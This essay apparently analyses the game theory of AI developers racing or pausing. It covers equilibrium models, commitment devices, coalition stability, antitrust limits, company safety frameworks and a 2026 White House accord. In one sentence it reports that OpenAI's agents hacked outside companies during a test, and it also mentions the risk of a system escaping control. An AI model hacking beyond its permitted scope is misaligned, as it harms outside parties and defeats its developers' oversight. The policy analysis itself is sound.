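Suppose the two firms are level with each other and exactly on the safety line. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) = 0.5 with no hazard, so each firm's future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40, or four years of its present profit. If both race, their profits grow twice as fast, at α − β = 1, but the hazard acts like an extra discount of 0.9. Each firm's future is then worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, or about three and a half years of its present profit.

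Both firms would rather pace than race, but either outcome is an equilibrium. Neither firm gains by speeding up if each expects the other to pace, because its rival would see this and race too. But if each expects the other to race whatever happens, slowing down doesn't help either of them.

### Why there are two cutoffs

In most versions of the model, the hazard changes as the frontier moves, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the safety line as valuable as it is under the actual, changing hazard. In the example above, the effective and actual hazards are the same.

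What the firms can sustain depends on where the effective hazard lies:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example, permanent racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, which is 1.0, either can last.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last, but racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

The lower cutoff comes from what a firm can guarantee itself by racing. A firm that races from the safety line never falls behind its rival. The rival cannot raise the hazard any further, and it can reduce the racer's profit most by racing too. The racer therefore gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. Profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and 5% when both pace. If the annual hazard is below the extra 5%, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, and either firm would break a promise to pace.

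The upper cutoff depends on a different comparison: racing versus slowing down when the rival will never slow down. A leader on the safety line can keep the frontier safe for a while by pacing. Pacing avoids a hazard of 9% a year but gives up half of the 20% growth that the leader's own racing would bring. The leader loses the same amount from the rival's progress either way, so β drops out of the calculation. The leader does better by racing until the hazard reaches 10% a year.

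The table shows the change at three levels of hazard. The fourth column gives the value to a leader so far ahead that it can pace without a racing follower ever catching up.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, follower races | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.333 | Either |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.333 | Pacing |

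The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so it widens when a rival's progress hurts more. If β were 1.8 instead of 1, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and the upper one would not move. Fierce competition makes joint pacing easier to sustain here, though it doesn't make it easier for a firm to slow down first. When both firms race, each loses most of what it gains from its own progress to the other's progress.

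These cutoffs would be much higher for a company whose profits respond strongly to progress. If racing at full speed doubled a firm's profit every year, α would be about 0.69 a year. With *g* still at one half, racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of about 0.35 a year, or a 29% chance of disaster within a year. Nobody has estimated the effective hazard for real AI companies, so the model cannot show which of the three cases they are in.

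### What a leader risks by slowing first

In July, Axios described a consensus among AI developers that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". This is true between the cutoffs if the rival is determined to race. Fudenberg and Koh work through such a case with a hazard that is zero on the safety line and rises in proportion to the distance above it. They choose the slope so that the effective hazard is again 0.9, and keep the other values from the example.

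The leader starts on the line with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts with 0.10. The leader could pace until the follower catches up, which would take 0.2 units of time, or two years on the ten-year scale. If it then found the follower still racing and raced too, it would get 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, with 0.150 from the two safe years and 0.189 from the race that follows. It would get 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it does not slow down.

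The difference is only 1.5%. If the follower instead joined the leader in pacing once they were level, the same slowdown would be worth 0.370. A leader choosing between these two plans should therefore slow down if it thinks the follower is more than 17% likely to join. With a lead of one month instead of one year, a chance of about 1% would be enough, because the leader would soon learn whether the follower would join and would have lost very little by then.

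Near parity, the leader therefore loses little by trying restraint, as long as it can see its rival's response and restart at once. Roussel and colleagues found that racing dominates near parity, but in their model each state makes a single choice, so a state that pauses has no chance to respond when its rival races on.

A long lead makes this kind of restraint harder. In the constant-hazard example, a leader more than about three years ahead will not pace even if the follower would join it later. It would have to wait about six years for the follower to catch up, and the reward of joint pacing would come too late to make up for the lost growth. Above the upper hazard cutoff, a leader on the safety line paces however far ahead it is. In this model, a dominant company therefore pauses alone only when the hazard is high enough to justify pausing without any prospect of cooperation.

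### When the leader stops and when it keeps going

The follower in the pacing equilibrium always races until it catches up. Racing raises the follower's profit without adding to the hazard. It also shortens the leader's wait, which makes the leader more willing to hold back.

The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety line, then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. The best distance may be zero, meaning the leader pauses immediately, or infinite, meaning it never pauses. With a constant hazard, the best distance is always one of these two, because any gain from waiting for the follower is largest if the leader starts waiting immediately.

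When the hazard rises with distance, the firms may race briefly before pausing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which safety moves at nine tenths of full speed and the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff. The leader is already above the line, but it races a little further because a higher capability will bring it more profit during the pause. Its lead does not grow, since the follower is racing too. The follower catches up with the leader before safety does. Both firms then pause until safety catches up, and then pace together. An observer who saw only the first stage could easily conclude that the leader did not intend to stop.

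Two level firms above the line must also decide whether safety is close enough to be worth waiting for. While they wait, their profits don't grow and the hazard continues. In the constant-hazard example, they will pause if safety will take no more than about 15 months to catch up. If it will take longer, they race forever, even though they are following the pacing equilibrium. At a hazard of 20% a year, well above the upper cutoff, they will wait for up to 33 months.

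A high hazard therefore does not guarantee a pause from every starting point. If companies let their systems get far ahead of safety, a pause they could have kept a few years earlier may no longer be in their interest.

### What happens after a breach

A firm will keep pacing only if it expects to lose something by speeding up. Under the simplest threat, which game theorists call a grim trigger, both firms pace until either one speeds up, and then both race forever. In the worked example, a firm that breaks the arrangement exchanges a future worth 0.40 for one worth 0.345, a loss of about 14%. It never gets a lead, because its rival starts racing at the same moment.

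A threat to race works only if the firm would carry it out. A firm would do so between the cutoffs, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Above the upper cutoff, the threat might not be credible, because a leader would rather slow down than keep racing, but the firms do not need the threat there.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that when permanent racing is a credible threat, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing at every capability level they will reach. The result holds even if the firms' profits differ. A company that earns much less from its present systems than its rival may prefer joint racing at some capability level, which would rule out permanent pacing even if its rival always preferred joint pacing.

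The punishment does not have to last forever. In the pacing equilibrium described earlier, firms respond only to their current positions. If one firm moves ahead, the other races to catch up, and then both can return to pacing. This rule supports permanent pacing under the same condition as the grim trigger. It would probably suit real companies better, because under a grim trigger one false accusation would commit both to racing permanently.

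Two firms could have a stable agreement with each other and still expose the public to a risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that very patient firms could agree to take turns at risky development, which is more profitable for them than pacing. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own will follow. This requires the discount rate and the hazard to add up to less than α, which they do not in the worked example.

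The firms' shared interest in survival also limits the danger somewhat. If one firm pauses, its rival still has a reason to avoid a disaster that would end its own profits, and that protects the firm that paused. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to calculate a maximum probability of disaster by any given date. Their result applies when firms discount the future at more than α and safety moves at more than half of full speed. It holds in every equilibrium, even if each firm's choices depend on the whole history of play.

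### Stopping for good when everyone can see it

*Racing to Ruin* models a more drastic decision, closer to abandoning frontier development than to pausing it. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and then it can never restart, perhaps because it has broken up its research teams. The hazard comes only from developing new technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, while they keep earning profits from what they have already built.

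When firms can observe each other's progress immediately, the frontier always stops between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never got beyond the starting point. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would go no further. That belief makes continuing look as attractive as possible, because the firm expects to keep everything it gains. When the hazard is too high even for a firm with that belief, no firm wants to continue alone.

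Fudenberg and Koh use this to show why the race cannot go past the upper limit. Suppose both firms have reached it and one stops. The other now faces a rival that will go no further, so it finds that more progress is not worth the hazard and stops too. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and it prefers that to continuing to race against an active rival. The argument extends to any number of firms. The last firm still active would stop, so the one before it can stop and expect the last to follow, and so on back to the first.

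If one firm visibly stops before the upper limit, the other does not stop immediately. It still gains more from progress than it loses from the hazard, so it continues for a while. If two firms planned to stop together before the limit, each would want to break the plan and take the lead. So the firms either stop at different times before the upper limit or stop together when they reach it.

One of the paper's examples shows how late that can be. Two firms compete for customers, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially with capability. When the firms are level, a small step forward raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from having a better product and 0.5 from taking the rival's customers. The upper limit is the capability at which the hazard reaches 0.8. A monopolist stops sooner because it already holds about 87% of the market and has few customers left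 to win.

For comparison, the first row of the table shows where the two firms would stop if they could bind themselves to stop together. They would then ignore the 0.5, since customers who switch from one firm to the other add nothing to their joint profit.

| Stopping point | Capability | Hazard when they stop | Chance of disaster before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms bound to stop together | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
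| Monopolist (lower limit) | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

With these values, if one firm has the role of stopping first and picks its best moment, it waits until the upper limit, and both firms stop there. A disaster will probably have happened by then. The model supports the claim that a visible race between rational companies ends without an enforcer, but it gives much less reason to expect the race to end at a safe point.

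The result also depends on the hazard ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if the systems firms have already built remain dangerous. A firm then bears the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so only the increase in hazard from further progress gives it a reason to stop. With the values in the table, that increase is never enough, because a firm already facing a severe risk has little future left to protect, and the firms would race forever.

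In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, existing systems remain dangerous, but waiting helps because safety work makes them safer over time. Whether a stop can sustain itself therefore depends partly on whether that work continues during the stop and succeeds in making existing systems safer.

If firms could restart, the upper limit would no longer hold, because each could threaten to resume, and such threats might keep a race going longer. The same threats might also support an earlier stop, much as the threat of racing supports pacing in the other paper.

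### The objection that the game ends

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no rational developer, whether a company or a state, would choose to pause, however dangerous it thinks the technology is. The argument starts from the folk theorem, a game theory result that players in a repeated game can cooperate if they value future cooperation more than the immediate gain from cheating. According to the post, AI development differs because it has an end. At some level of capability, the leader's advantage starts to reinforce itself, its rivals give up, and no rounds remain in which to punish it for cheating.

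Cooperation can pay even when the game is certain to end eventually. Suppose two developers repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the first payoff table, and each round has a 10% chance of being the last. If both keep pausing, each gets 3 per round over an expected ten rounds, for a total of 30. A developer that races gets 4 once and then 1 per round over an expected nine more rounds, for a total of 13. Cooperation would still pay if the chance of another round were as low as one third.

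The post acknowledges in a footnote that the folk theorem can still apply when a game ends at random. The remaining objection is that a developer can choose to end this game and wins a prize by doing so. In the same example, a developer that could win outright by racing would do so for any prize above 30. If racing also brought a 40% chance of a disaster that left it with nothing, the prize would have to exceed 50. If the developer valued that disaster at −100 instead of zero, the threshold would rise to about 117.

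Fudenberg and Koh's models differ from the post in assuming no such prize. Profit rises smoothly with capability, and no level of capability forces the follower to give up. In the worked example, a firm with a one-year lead earns 35% more than its follower, and that ratio never changes if both race. Only a disaster can end the game, and it ruins the firm that caused it. A firm that starts to sprint also cannot outrun a rival that sees it and sprints too.

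In the assurance game, neither developer wants to race past a paused rival, so they don't need future rounds to deter cheating. The finite-game objection therefore holds only if winning is valuable enough to turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

The post also makes an argument for defection that does not depend on the game ending. Since nobody knows the relevant probabilities, the argument goes, a developer should choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. A developer that pauses might regret losing an enormous prize to a rival, whereas one that defects would at worst regret getting caught and punished. But this leaves out the possibility that the defector causes a disaster. If the status quo is worth 3, victory 30, getting caught −5 and disaster −100, the worst regret from pausing is 27, for the missed victory. The worst regret from defecting is only 8 if disaster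 is left out, so the rule favours defection, but it rises to 103 if disaster is included, and the rule then favours pausing.

A commenter on the post made the related point that AI systems themselves might win, leaving every country and company worse off. The author replied that the argument does assume a positive prize, and that a risk of devastation would turn the prize into a lottery. The author also argued that this risk makes the problem harder, because outsiders cannot tell whether a paused rival is using its computing power for safety work or for a secret sprint. The basic versions of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that this difficulty does not exist.

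If developers can observe each other well, a pause requires less trust than the post claims. The post says a developer must be almost certain that its rival will not defect. The leader in the earlier example needed only a 17% chance that its rival would join the pause, because it could watch what happened and resume development.

No one knows whether a winning threshold exists. So far, none of the leading American companies has gained an advantage that the others could not overcome. Automated AI research could change this by letting a small lead grow quickly. If developers came to believe that such a threshold was close, they would have more reason to race, even if they were wrong.

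Firms may still restrain themselves in a race with a finish line. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race to AGI, one firm's credible commitment to caution also slows its competitors and may leave all of them better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Restraint in that model depends on rivals believing the commitment, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models it depends on rivals seeing what a firm does, and the firm does not have to bind itself.

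The LessWrong author tentatively suggests that countries develop AI jointly, so that they would cross any threshold together. That would remove the private prize, the part of the objection that Fudenberg and Koh's models do not resolve.

### Two firms, a known hazard and a fixed pace of safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two firms, each of which can respond fully to the other. With three firms, one that sees a rival racing cannot punish it without also ending the arrangement with the rival that kept its word. A third firm that expected little from pacing could also set off a race among all of them. *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms, but only when the stop is permanent and everyone can see it.

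In both models, only the leader's capability affects the hazard, so a follower can safely race to catch up. That would no longer be true if a second advanced system added to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that the first firm to stop might then even encourage its rival, because stopping would lower the hazard the rival faced.

The two firms know the hazard and agree on it. If they disagreed, both could race, as in the simpler games. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 races anyway, and one that believes it is 0.9 will not slow down while its rival races. The firms must also agree on the safety threshold. A company that honestly thought its new system was safe would look like a defector to a rival that set the threshold lower.

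Nobody in the model can speed up safety work, but doing so could matter a great deal. If safety in the worked example moved at 0.6 of full speed instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The hazard of 0.9 would then be above both, and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Faster safety work would therefore make a race less dangerous and could also remove the expectation that keeps it going.

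This has a limit when the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the line. If the hazard rises slowly enough, permanent racing remains an equilibrium even when safety moves almost as fast as a racing firm. A race that barely outruns safety is not very dangerous, so the firms have little reason to stop it.

In practice, companies decide how much to spend on safety, and a pause could free staff and computing power for it. That would make waiting more attractive than it is in the model. But one company's safety research would also protect its rival, so each might leave the work to the other.

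In the model, the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared somewhat about the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower hazards than they do there. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. For states, α and β would have to measure security and power as well as profit, and a government that feared domination by its rival might value staying ahead very highly.

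## What makes a commitment binding, and who stays outside it

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models can hold back without promising anything, because each sees its rival's moves and responds at once. Developers that cannot watch each other so closely have to rely on each other's promises. A promise is reliable only if the company that made it will still want to keep it later, or will have no choice. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party makes its promises and threats believable by giving up some of its options. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy expects it to fight.

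Schelling took another example from company law, where being open to lawsuits helps a company borrow because lenders can hold it to repayment. An AI developer that wants rivals to trust its pause needs a similar constraint. It could lease its largest data centre to somebody else for six months, or deposit money that the other developers collect if it resumes early.

### Promises with and without conditions

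In the prisoner's dilemma from the first payoff table, racing always earns a developer one point more than pausing. A two-point penalty for racing reverses that, so if both developers face the penalty, they both pause. If only A faces it, A pauses while B races, and A gets 0, so a developer in that game should not bind itself alone. In the assurance game, a developer can bind itself alone. B gets 4 by pausing alongside A and only 3 by racing past it, so B pauses too once it knows that A cannot restart.

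A conditional commitment is safer when a developer does not know which game its rival is playing. Suppose A commits to pause if B makes the same commitment, and to race otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 3 if it joins and at most 1 if it refuses, because A will then race. So B joins, and A joins for the same reason. Both pause even though they play only once and cannot punish cheating in a later round.

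Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a general version of this in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). With suitable conditional commitments, two players can reach any combination of payoffs the game allows, including averages over several outcomes, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer can guarantee itself 1 by racing. Joint pausing gives both developers more than 1, so they can reach it through such commitments.

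Conditional commitments can also lead to many worse outcomes. A could commit to racing with probability two thirds while B always pauses, and threaten to race for certain if B refuses. A's expected payoff would then be about 3.7 and B's would be 1, no more than B gets from an ordinary race. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. The theorem shows what conditional commitments can achieve, but the developers still have to agree on which ones to make.

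The theorem assumes that each party's commitment can respond to the other's, and that both then act as their commitments require. Two computer programs could do this by reading each other's code before acting, but companies would find it much harder. If each company promises to pause once the other has paused, neither will ever pause, even if both are sincere. They avoid this deadlock only if each promise depends on what the other company has committed to do, and someone has to write the two promises so that they are compatible.

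A company can read a rival's published policy, but the policy may not govern what the rival does. The board can amend it, executives can decide that an exception applies, and engineers can interpret "capability" narrowly. To meet the theorem's condition, a company would have to show its competitors the rule that will actually decide its behaviour, and show that it cannot replace that rule later. Any condition in the rule must also refer to something the parties can check, which is difficult if one of them can train a model in secret.

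### Why only four of six developers pause

With more than two developers, some may prefer to keep working while the others pause. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem among states in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Each country benefits when others cut pollution but would rather not pay to cut its own. The same reasoning applies to companies if each pause makes everyone a little safer.

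Suppose there are six developers. Each time one pauses, all six gain 3, but the one that pauses also loses 10. A lone pauser loses 7 overall, so nobody pauses alone. If all six pause, each gains 18 − 10 = 8. The table gives the payoffs for every number of pausers.

| Developers pausing | Each pauser gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
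| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | – |

In Barrett's approach, the members of an agreement decide together what is best for the group, while each developer decides for itself whether to be a member. Three members would each get −1, so they would dissolve the agreement and go back to racing. Four members would keep the agreement, since each gets 2. None of the four leaves, because the other three would then dissolve the agreement and the one that left would get 0.

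A fifth developer would get 5 points by joining the four, but it gets 12 by staying out. If it joined, it could later leave and expect the remaining four to carry on without it. The agreement therefore stops at four members, and the six developers together get 32 points instead of the 48 they would get from a full pause. Each would also rather be one of the two outsiders, so all six may wait for others to sign first.

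Reducing what developers give up by pausing does not necessarily bring in more members. If each developer gives up 5 points instead of 10 by pausing, two are enough to make an agreement worth keeping, and a third would get 4 points by joining and 6 by staying out. So only two pause, and the six together get 26 points out of a possible 78. If each gives up 16 points, an agreement is worthwhile only if all six join. They all do, but each gains just 2 points. Barrett reached a similarly gloomy conclusion about treaties, finding that many countries join when cooperation gains them little, and few join when it would gain them a lot.

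The developers might try to avoid this by agreeing that the pause ends as soon as anyone leaves. A member that left would then lose 8 points. But if one did leave, the other five would still get 5 each by continuing the pause and nothing by racing again. The one that left could expect them to continue, and would get 15. The clause works only if the five cannot waive it, which means giving up the option to continue without the member that left, as Schelling recommended. If all six could make binding commitments to pause only while everyone else did, the full pause would be stable.

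### When one racer endangers everyone

The first example assumes that each additional developer that pauses makes the world somewhat safer. That may be reasonable for misuse, since criminals would have fewer powerful systems to exploit. It fits less well if the main danger is a single system escaping control, because one developer still building could cause a disaster that harms every developer.

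Suppose instead that the benefit of 18 arrives only when all six pause. A developer that pauses while anyone else races loses 10 and gains nothing. If the other five are pausing, the sixth gets 8 by joining them and 0 by racing. Everyone is pivotal, meaning each developer's choice decides whether the pause succeeds, and nobody can enjoy the benefit from outside. The full pause is now self-enforcing and needs no clause that threatens to end it.

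Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, and a developer needs a lot of confidence in the others before it pauses. If it thinks its five rivals will each pause independently with the same probability, that probability must be at least 89% for pausing to be worthwhile. With a single rival and the same payoffs, 56% would be enough.

One developer that does not share the others' fear is enough to make the agreement collapse. If it values safety from disaster at 6 instead of 18, it gets 6 − 10 = −4 from joining, so it races even when the other five have stopped. The other five would each lose 10 by continuing to pause, so they restart. In the first example, an unconcerned developer could have been one of the two outsiders, and the other four would have kept their pause.

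Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, so it may lose more from a slowdown than a developer that could resume later. Nvidia would not have to sign an agreement limiting developers' training unless it trained frontier models itself. It would be a much bigger problem if a developer shared Huang's view and refused to sign.

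### Four ways to organise a pause

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and selling it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models, restrict access to those already on sale and publish no related research. Work would resume once the developers had studied the danger and put adequate precautions in place.

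The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in what would make a developer stop.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Who could penalise a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Customers, staff and the public |
| Collective agreement | A promise to the other developers | The other developers, through the courts if the promise is a valid contract |
| Shared auditor | An agreement to stop if any model the auditor tests fails | The auditor, or a court if the contract provides for it |
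| Law | A legal duty to test and to pause | A regulator, with fines or other penalties |

Public pressure can affect a company that has made no commitment. Alaga and Schuett note that a developer that refuses to run the tests may still face demands to stop once the public learns that a rival's model has failed and several other developers have paused. How much those demands hurt the company depends on how much its customers and employees care.

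A shared auditor makes it easier for developers to interpret each other's commitments. It sees every participant's results, applies the same test to each and tells them all when one model fails. A developer also has less reason to hide a bad result, since its rivals have to stop too. If the rule bound only that developer, it would lose part of its lead by reporting honestly.

Alaga and Schuett leave the scheme's most difficult definitions open, including what level of danger should trigger a pause and which models count as similar. A rival whose model has a different design, or learned from different data, could argue that the failure was irrelevant to its own model. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but those who agreed could still disagree about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous.

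Developers of open-weight models could not fully take part, because nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded. Alaga and Schuett therefore want participants not to publish the parameters of frontier models. This would exclude companies whose whole strategy is to publish them, including some of those closest behind the American leaders.

Events in 2026 resembled the first half of this scheme. OpenAI paused its training after its agents hacked outside companies during a test in July, but no agreement required its competitors to stop work on similar systems. A company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage, which the coordinated step is meant to prevent.

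### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to pause together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals can often set technical or safety standards together, and courts weigh the benefits of those agreements against the harm to competition. But courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without weighing its benefits, and a promise by the leading developers to stop improving their products could look very much like one. Companies that violate the act risk fines and private lawsuits for triple damages, and their executives can go to prison.

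Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its rule against competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court answered that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is dangerous. In 1969 the government sued the American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. Their agreement made the public less safe, while an AI pause would aim to make it safer, but both involve competitors deciding together how fast to innovate.

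Antitrust law also keeps a developer from credibly offering to let its rivals sue if it breaks the agreement, the tool that Schelling thought so useful. A court is unlikely to enforce an illegal agreement, so the second version of coordinated pausing depends, much like the first, on the parties' goodwill or their threat to resume racing.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third-party auditor could avoid some of these concerns. Each company would have its own contract with the auditor, and the competitors would not need to talk to each other. But this would give them only partial protection. Courts have found illegal agreements among companies that each dealt only with a common middleman, when the evidence showed that each joined because it knew the others would. An arrangement in which a shared auditor makes all its clients stop when one fails a test depends on each client knowing that the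 others will join.

The law is much more lenient toward companies that act separately. A developer may stop on its own, or slow down when it sees its rivals do so, provided it has no agreement with them. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models is therefore legally safer than a written pact, though a pact would be clearer. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all.

Sam Altman made a similar distinction in September, when he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is correct for steps a company takes alone, such as inviting in outside evaluators, but may not be for a joint limit on the speed of progress. Dario Amodei's plan, as ABC News describes it, relied on the US government to help coordinate the companies, which could give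 them legal protection and an enforcer.

Congress could exempt a defined safety agreement from antitrust law. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan. But private plaintiffs could still sue, and a later administration could reverse the department's position. Developers that want a pause to last for years would need the exemption.

### Company frameworks that depend on competitors

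The leading companies have published safety frameworks that describe the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Some of these promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

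Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. The company dropped that promise in the policy's third version, in February 2026. *Time* reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders both believed the company was ahead in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

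Anthropic's condition suits a dominant leader. If rivals were nearly level with it, Anthropic could truthfully say that it had no real lead, and its promise would not bind it. OpenAI's condition concerns a careless rival. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead each of them to lower its standards somewhat, although a company that kept OpenAI's extra conditions could not lower them to the rival's level.

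Both clauses are reasonable responses to the fear of being the only careful company. But unlike the conditional commitments in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, neither clause obliges the company to stop when its rivals stop. A competitor that reads them learns when the promise becomes weaker, but not how the company would reciprocate if the competitor showed restraint.

Since January 2026, California has been able to enforce parts of these frameworks. Its SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still amend its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the state can punish it for ignoring its own rules but not for writing exceptions into them. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company that investors value at a trillion dollars.

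### Anthropic's voluntary steps

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic took several steps that went beyond its written policy. Parekh reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November until January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it immediately.

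Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is significant because, by Amodei's estimate, the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. A company that only wanted good publicity could have given up less, so these steps are evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously.

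These measures do not bind Anthropic. Amodei called them experiments and said they were not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end any of them without breaking its word. They also do not depend on what competitors do. A rival that also slowed down would have no promise from Anthropic that the delay would continue.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a broader promise that is even harder to enforce. He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks AI can be built safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Because the condition is Anthropic's own belief, only Anthropic can know when it is met, and outsiders have no independent way to check.

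### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies training frontier models. These companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of the whole system.

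The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This objection is serious, because a company that writes its own controls also decides the standard the auditor will apply.

The accord's auditors report to the company's own board, whereas the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett had in mind would warn competitors so that everyone could stop. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may raise capability, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still race. This helps explain why Huang could sign it less than three weeks after rejecting the call for a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the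 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for later laws. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start". Regular meetings could help companies learn whether their rivals would rather pause together or race ahead. But the participants would have to be careful about antitrust law if they moved from discussing safety standards to discussing the speed of development.

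The White House has some influence over companies that sign a commitment and do nothing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. They also describe the administration as already running what amounts to an approval system for advanced models. A company might therefore keep a merely moral promise because it needs the government's goodwill for its next release. That pressure depends on what the president wants, and this president has resisted calls to slow down.

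Several important developers did not sign, including Amazon, whose Ergo was the highest-scoring American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, and all the Chinese companies. Their absence may not matter much for auditing rules, since each company's controls are useful even if others have none. It would matter a great deal if the signatories later tried to turn the accord into a pause.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

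Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called in September for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His November essay turned this into five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them as follows:

- Companies assess the risks whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use, as well as at release, and disclose serious incidents.
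- The government or licensed third parties test models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

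The last principle is very close to a legal duty to pace. The waiting period would slow how quickly AI helps build its successors, though a company could keep working with its older models in the meantime. Both would be binding in the strict sense, because a regulator could stop a company that wanted to continue.

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days required by law, while Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. One would expect this difference from a company that prefers joint restraint to racing but fears falling behind. It will accept a wait four to six times as long if its competitors have to accept it too. Like the leaders' statements at Davos, the difference fits both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

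A company can also ask for a strict law that it does not expect Congress to pass. Anthropic's record gives some grounds for suspecting it of this. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the main proposal then before Congress, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. The November principles are far more demanding, so either the company changed its position within six weeks or the draft never represented all it would accept. Whether Anthropic supports a bill with the stronger terms will be better evidence of its position than either document.

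### The bills in Congress

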